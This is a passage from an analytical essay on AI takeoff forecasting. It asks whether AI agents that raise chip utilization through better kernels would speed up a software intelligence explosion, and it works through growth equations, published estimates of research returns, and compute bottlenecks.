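Multiplied together, these gains come to 4 to 14 orders of magnitude. Forethought lowers the upper end to 10 because some of the gains may overlap. The first row has the widest range, and it depends on applying a scaling law for language models to the brain, which may learn completely differently. Forethought acknowledges that the estimate involves a fair amount of guesswork, and notes that the largest measured improvement in training efficiency was about two orders of magnitude over three years, for models matching GPT-2.

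A utilization gain of 2.5x, slightly above the middle estimate in the previous section, is 0.4 orders of magnitude. It adds to the 13 because both papers compare the FLOP needed for training, not the time chips take to perform them. Davidson and colleagues say that gains other than training efficiency would raise their estimate somewhat, but a rise from 13 to 13.4 is far smaller than the uncertainty in the estimate.

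### Do the models miss a fast gain?

Takeoff models may miss a sudden gain in utilization because their curves are smooth. In the Full Takeoff Model and *GATE*, software improves at a rate that depends on research effort and on how far software has already come. If AI agents became good enough at writing kernels to double a company's throughput in a few months, neither model would show the jump unless somebody entered it by hand. Extending the slow historical rise in utilization would miss it too. Forethought lists its own assumption of smooth trends as a limitation.

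AI labour might also raise utilization faster than it improves other kinds of software. In one of Forethought's calculations, AI systems provide 900 times as much research labour, but software progress speeds up only 15-fold, partly because the compute available for experiments stays the same. Without that constraint, the same formula would give a speedup of about 230-fold. Kernel search needs so little compute that the constraint would slow it much less, though testing and deployment would still take time.

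The modellers' best reply is that a one-time gain of 2.5x is small compared with the progress they already forecast. The table shows how long each trend would take to produce the same gain.

| Trend | Pace | Time for a 2.5x gain |
|---|---|---|
| Full Takeoff Model, without AI automation | 4 orders of magnitude in 12 years | 14 months |
| Dean, leading company's compute | 3.4x a year | 9 months |
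| Full Takeoff Model, with AI automation | 4 orders of magnitude in 5 years | 6 months |
| Forethought, recent effective compute | 10x a year | 5 months |
| Forethought, software just after full automation | doubling every 11 days | 2 weeks |

The last row uses Forethought's median assumption that full automation speeds up software progress eightfold. A one-off gain that would be worth months today would then be worth about two weeks. Forethought's range for that speedup runs from 2 to 32, so this uncertainty is much larger than the whole utilization gain. Forethought's main result is a probability of about 60% that software alone will produce at least three years of AI progress within one year. That requires the equivalent of a 1,000-fold increase in effective compute (three orders of magnitude), so the utilization gain of 0.4 orders of magnitude would change the outcome only in simulations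 that were already close to the threshold.

Davidson's simulations put the length of takeoff between 0.8 and 12.5 years (the 10th and 90th percentiles), so moving the best guess of 5 years by six months makes little difference. The sudden jumps Davidson considered were much larger. Open Philanthropy's report puts the probability of a jump worth more than ten years of earlier progress at about 6%.

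The effect on takeoff also depends on when the gain arrives. If companies double their utilization before AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, they reach both of Davidson's milestones earlier, but the time between them hardly changes. Only a gain that arrives between the milestones shortens takeoff. *An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an online post, treats investment, hardware efficiency and software efficiency as finite pools of possible gains. In its model, takeoff is faster when more of the software pool remains at the start. The post sets some parameters arbitrarily and has no pool for utilization, but a small pool would describe a bounded gain better than a steady growth rate does. Engineers and AI agents are already raising utilization, so less of that pool may remain when takeoff begins.

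The modellers' reply is weaker if the gap between partial and full automation is small. Davidson's best guess is that full automation requires four orders of magnitude more effective compute than 20% automation, but he considers anything from one to eight plausible. If it requires only one, a 2.5x gain in utilization covers 40% of the gap on a log scale. Forethought also cites Erdil and Barnett, who doubt that a software-driven acceleration would last for more than one order of magnitude of algorithmic progress. If they are right, a 2.5x utilization gain would add substantially to that progress, and a model that omitted it would noticeably underestimate how far AI could progress on existing chips.

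## One-off gain or compounding input

Doubling the throughput of a company's chips doubles the work they can do. If AI systems do the company's research on those chips, the extra throughput also lets them do more research, which improves the software and raises effective compute again. The final gain could be much larger than the original doubling.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) explains this feedback with a toy example. A company has one AI researcher, which writes one paper a month, and two papers double the software's efficiency. The same chips can then run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers and the one after that takes 18, the doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, so progress slows. If the second doubling takes only three papers, and each later one takes 1.5 times as many as the last, the doublings take 2, 1.5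 and 1.1 months. The total approaches eight months as the doublings continue, so in theory the software becomes infinitely efficient after eight months.

If better kernels let the chips run two AI researchers from the start, every doubling takes half as long. But the first company still slows down, and the second still accelerates and reaches its limit after four months.

### A growth model with utilization in it

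A more general version needs two equations:

$$\text{growth rate of } S = a\,S^{-\beta}R^{\lambda}, \qquad R = m\,C\,S$$

S is the level of software, C is the fixed stock of chips, and m is the utilization factor, which is 1 today and 2 if throughput doubles. Effective compute is the product of these three. The research input, R, is proportional to effective compute because AI does all the research. The exponent β measures how quickly improvements become harder to find, and λ measures how much extra research input helps. If λ is 0.5, doubling the input makes software grow only 1.4 times as fast, because researchers working in parallel duplicate some of each other's work. The constant a sets the starting pace.

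The returns to software research, r = λ/β, are the number of times software doubles when cumulative research input doubles. Forethought's simulations use a similar equation without m. The results below are an original derivation, not published estimates. They assume that m rises once, that the company keeps the same share of its chips on research, that λ and β stay constant, and that software has no ceiling.

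Putting the second equation into the first gives

$$\text{growth rate of } S = a\,(mC)^{\lambda}\,S^{\lambda-\beta}$$

A rise in m immediately multiplies the growth rate by m^λ. Software then passes through the same levels as it would have otherwise, but m^λ times as fast. With m = 2 and λ = 0.5, progress that would have taken 14 months takes 10.

If r is below 1, growth slows as software improves, and the head start settles at a fixed ratio. Software eventually ends up higher by a factor of m^(r/(1−r)). Effective compute also includes m itself, so its total gain is

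$$m \times m^{r/(1-r)} = m^{1/(1-r)}$$

At r = 0.5, a doubling of research input becomes a fourfold gain. The doubling eventually makes software 2^0.5 times as good, which raises research input again and improves software by another factor of 2^0.25, and so on. The exponents 1 + 0.5 + 0.25 + … add up to 2, so the total gain is 2^2.

If r is exactly 1, software grows exponentially at a permanently higher rate. If r is above 1, growth accelerates until software in the model becomes infinite in finite time, and the time this takes shrinks by a factor of m^λ. For m = 2 and λ = 0.5, that factor is about 1.4, so 18 months would shrink to just under 13.

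When r is below 1, the amplification takes time to build up. The table shows how much doubling utilization increases effective compute, with λ = 0.5, if software would otherwise have started out doubling every six months.

| r | At once | After one year | After five years | Eventually |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 2 | 2.4 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.7 | 3.5 | 4 |
| 0.75 | 2 | 3.1 | 6.7 | 16 |
| 0.9 | 2 | 3.4 | 14 | 1,024 |

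The last figure has little practical meaning, because even after a century the gain would be only about half that. The more useful one-year column suggests that feedback would turn a doubling into a roughly 2.5- to 3.5-fold gain over the period that matters most for a fast takeoff.

In all of these cases, m leaves r unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) reaches the same conclusion with a different model, in which higher baseline research productivity can speed up progress without making it self-amplifying.

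### Why utilization cannot keep growing

Gains from utilization cannot compound without limit, because the hardware caps how many times utilization can double. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, use kernels as their example of a low ceiling. They expect AI to be better at some parts of AI development than others, and to produce temporary "growth spurts" that end when the part it is good at reaches its ceiling or stops being the bottleneck.

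Such a spurt might be short under the rule in Forethought's simulations, where r falls by the same amount with each doubling of software and reaches zero at the limit. For software as a whole, the median limit is 11 orders of magnitude away, or about 37 doublings, and an r that starts at 1.2 stays above 1 for the first six. The 2.5-fold headroom in utilization is only 1.3 doublings. Under the same rule, even if kernel research started with an r of 3, r would fall below 1 once utilization had risen about 1.8-fold. AI systems that improved only their own kernels could not sustain an acceleration for long. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* says more generally that limits always make accelerating growth one part of an S-curve.

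Searches also find the easy gains first. In the AdaExplore tests, for example, the later attempts added little. Interconnects' *Lossy self-improvement* predicts similar diminishing returns in AI research generally, with more repetition and waste as companies put more agents and compute into a problem. On that view, progress will look closer to linear than exponential in retrospect.

The derivation assumes that AI already does all the research when utilization rises. But agents are finding better kernels now, while people still do much of the research, so the feedback from those gains is weaker than the derivation implies.

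### Gains that recur and gains that grow

The best reason to expect more than a one-off gain is that new chips and model designs lower utilization until somebody rewrites the code, as the successive versions of FlashAttention show. AI agents could recover the lost throughput each time.

A gain that recurs with each generation of chips does not necessarily compound. Suppose a company replaces its chips every two years. New chips start at half of their eventual throughput, and human engineers take a year to bring them up to full speed at a steady rate. Average throughput over the two years is then 87.5% of the maximum. If agents do the same work in a month, the average rises to 99%, so the company gets 13% more from its chips. The same happens with each later generation, so average throughput stays 13% higher than it would have been without the agents. Counting a fresh doubling for each of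 five generations would wrongly give a 32-fold gain.

In the growth model, this recurring gain acts like a single step to m = 1.13. The gain lasts as long as the agents keep up with new hardware, and it makes research slightly faster throughout. For m to drive growth by itself, average utilization would have to rise every year.

Freeing engineers for other work adds another step of this kind. If a tenth of a company's technical staff optimized code and agents took over that work, its other research would have 11% more people. At λ = 0.5, research would go about 5% faster.

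Reinvesting revenue is a better route to compounding. More output per chip can mean more revenue per chip, and a company that spends the extra revenue on chips will expand faster every year. One model by Cunningham and colleagues includes such a loop, in which better AI raises output, which pays for more computing power and data, which improve AI further. Utilization cannot exceed 100%, but the stock of chips has no comparable limit, so a one-time gain in efficiency could raise growth for many years.

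However, this requires prices to hold up. Competitors have agents too, and once they can serve tokens as cheaply, much of the saving will probably go to customers. The supply of chips and electricity also limits how fast a company can expand, whatever its revenue. On balance, it makes sense for takeoff models to treat utilization as a bounded multiplier on compute and to attribute compounding growth to software and investment.

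### Estimates of r

The long-term effect of a utilization gain depends on whether r is above or below 1, and the evidence doesn't settle that. Researchers estimate r by comparing how fast an algorithm improved with how fast the research effort behind it grew. Forethought's 2025 paper on research automation collects these figures, mostly from work by Epoch AI:

| Field | Central estimate of r |
|---|---|
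| Computer chess | 0.8 |
| Linear programming | 1.1 |
| Computer vision, training efficiency | 1.4 |
| Reinforcement learning, data efficiency | 1.6 |
| Solvers for Boolean satisfiability, a logic problem | 3.5 |
| Algorithms in general | about 4 |

The computer vision estimate has the best data, but its 90% interval runs from 0.8 to 2.4. The estimate in the last row is much rougher. It divides a median improvement of 28% a year by growth of about 7% a year in the number of American programmers and computer science graduates. Forethought puts r for AI software at about 1 to 4, or 0.5 to 2 if the supply of chips stops growing.

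The later paper behind the simulations gives a median of 1.2 and a range of 0.4 to 3.6. Forethought starts from the 1.4 for computer vision, doubles it because better training also makes models more capable, and raises it to 4 to allow for improvements after pretraining. It then lowers the figure to 3 because compute for experiments is fixed, to 1.7 because hardware no longer keeps getting larger, and to 1.2 because software approaches its limits. The result is close to the starting point only because a threefold increase and a slightly larger decrease nearly cancel out, and most of the adjustments are judgement calls.

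Counting only gains in running efficiency, the category that includes better kernels for inference, the same paper estimates r at about 1 to 2.

Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, argues that a single r conflates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do at all, with efficiency, the amount of research AI does per unit of compute on those tasks. Better utilization raises efficiency. For progress to keep accelerating on fixed chips, the returns on both must exceed 1, since a million copies of a weak researcher may never have the idea that a strong one would.

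The central estimates of returns are 3.45 for capability and 1.07 for efficiency, with 95% intervals of 0.60 to 8.22 and 0.45 to 2.52. Progress kept accelerating in 49% of Tadepalli's simulations. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of them, and uncertainty about its rate of progress mattered more than uncertainty about all the other inputs combined. Progress kept accelerating in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency progress and in 85% of the fifth with the fastest.

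Tadepalli's equations also show how much the growth model above depends on AI doing all the research. Suppose AI can do half of the tasks and already supplies ten times as much labour as the human researchers. With the paper's estimate of how well tasks substitute for one another, doubling utilization would raise total research by only 11%, because people still have to do the other half. Even unlimited compute would give less than six times what the people would produce alone.

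### The compute bottleneck

Many people doubt that there will be a software intelligence explosion, in which AI software improves faster and faster on a fixed stock of chips, because research needs experiments as well as ideas. A company with enough chips for ten large experiments a year might choose better experiments if it had a thousand times as many AI researchers, but it still couldn't run more than ten.

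The strength of this objection depends on how well thinking can replace experiments, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute. Extra labour can make up for scarce compute if the elasticity is above 1, but if it is below 1, research output hits a ceiling that only more compute can raise. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, show that with an elasticity below 1, AI labour can't cause an intelligence explosion unless ideas get easier to find as software improves, which they consider fairly implausible.

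One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between research labour and compute comes from how four AI companies divided their spending between staff and chips as chips became cheaper between 2014 and 2024. One version of the model gave 2.58, which means that labour can easily replace compute. The other version, which assumed that research depends on the number of experiments run near the size of the company's largest model, gave −0.10. That is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which means that labour can't replace such experiments at all.

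Neither result is strong evidence. The analysis has only 27 data points and, for lack of better data, assumes that every company's research compute was always a third of its training compute. If that ratio changed over time, the second estimate could be badly wrong, because the assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant.

Kernel research largely avoids the bottleneck at the search stage, because testing a kernel takes little compute. The finished kernels also ease the bottleneck for other research, because faster code lets the same chips run more experiments. Forethought's simulations use a λ of 0.6 and give labour and experiments equal weight. With these values, doubling the throughput of the AI researchers alone would speed up software progress by a factor of 1.23 (2^0.3), and doubling the throughput of experiments as well would raise the factor to 1.52 (2^0.6).

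But more throughput may not allow more of the experiments that matter. Whitfill and Wu point out that better algorithms reduce the compute needed for research and for frontier training in the same proportion, so the number of frontier-scale experiments stays the same. Higher utilization has the same effect. Suppose a company has enough research compute to train its largest model ten times. If its chips become twice as productive, it can run 20 experiments of that size. If it also doubles the compute used to train its largest model, it can run only ten at the new size. The company avoids this bottleneck only if it doesn't build a bigger model, or if small experiments predict the results of large ones. OpenAI predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of the compute, which suggests that such predictions sometimes work.

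Training time is another bottleneck. New AI systems can take months to train, and faster training code shortens the wait, unlike adding researchers. A 1.5-fold speedup would cut a two-month run to 40 days. Further reductions would have to come from better algorithms, smaller models or more chips.

### Whether the feedback is visible yet

Cunningham and colleagues tried to measure whether AI progress already sustains its own acceleration. Their condition multiplies three quantities:

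$$\text{returns to research} \times \text{research gain per point} \times \text{points per unit of algorithmic progress} > 1$$

The points are on the Epoch Capabilities Index, a general measure of AI capabilities. Cunningham and colleagues set the returns to research at 1, because algorithmic efficiency and research effort both appear to have tripled each year. They estimate that multiplying algorithmic efficiency by 2.7 (one unit on a natural log scale) adds about 6.5 points. The condition then holds if each extra point makes AI research at least 15% more productive.

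Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain was around 9% per index point. They base this on reports from Anthropic staff that Claude made them four times as productive, and on the index's 16-point rise since early 2025, when AI's help with coding was not clearly above zero. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same period. They also think the fourfold figure is very likely an overestimate, and METR's survey of technical workers found gains of only 1.4 to 2 times. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that the feedback is not yet strong enough for a self-sustaining acceleration.

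This conclusion depends on the assumed rate of algorithmic progress. The paper also cites an estimate of 10x a year for all kinds of software improvement combined. With that figure and the same growth in research effort, the returns would be about 2.1 and the threshold would fall to about 7%, below the estimated 9%. Faster growth in research effort would raise the threshold again. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute devoted to internal coding inference had grown 100-fold in six months. In a note for METR (2026), two of the paper's authors call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

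The 9% is also an average over a period when AI went from helping little to helping a lot, so the most recent points have probably added more than the early ones. Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. In tests of research decisions, Claude Mythos Preview beat human researchers 64% of the time, up from 50% for the models released in 2025. Lines of code are a poor measure of research, but both trends suggest the feedback is getting stronger.

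A burst of kernel improvements could make that trend hard to interpret, because it would speed up progress whether or not r is above 1. In the growth model with r = 0.5, doubling utilization makes software grow 41% faster at first, but growth returns to its old rate after about five months. With r above 1, the growth rate keeps rising. To tell the two cases apart, an observer would need to follow the growth rate for many months after the burst and subtract the effect of any new chips.
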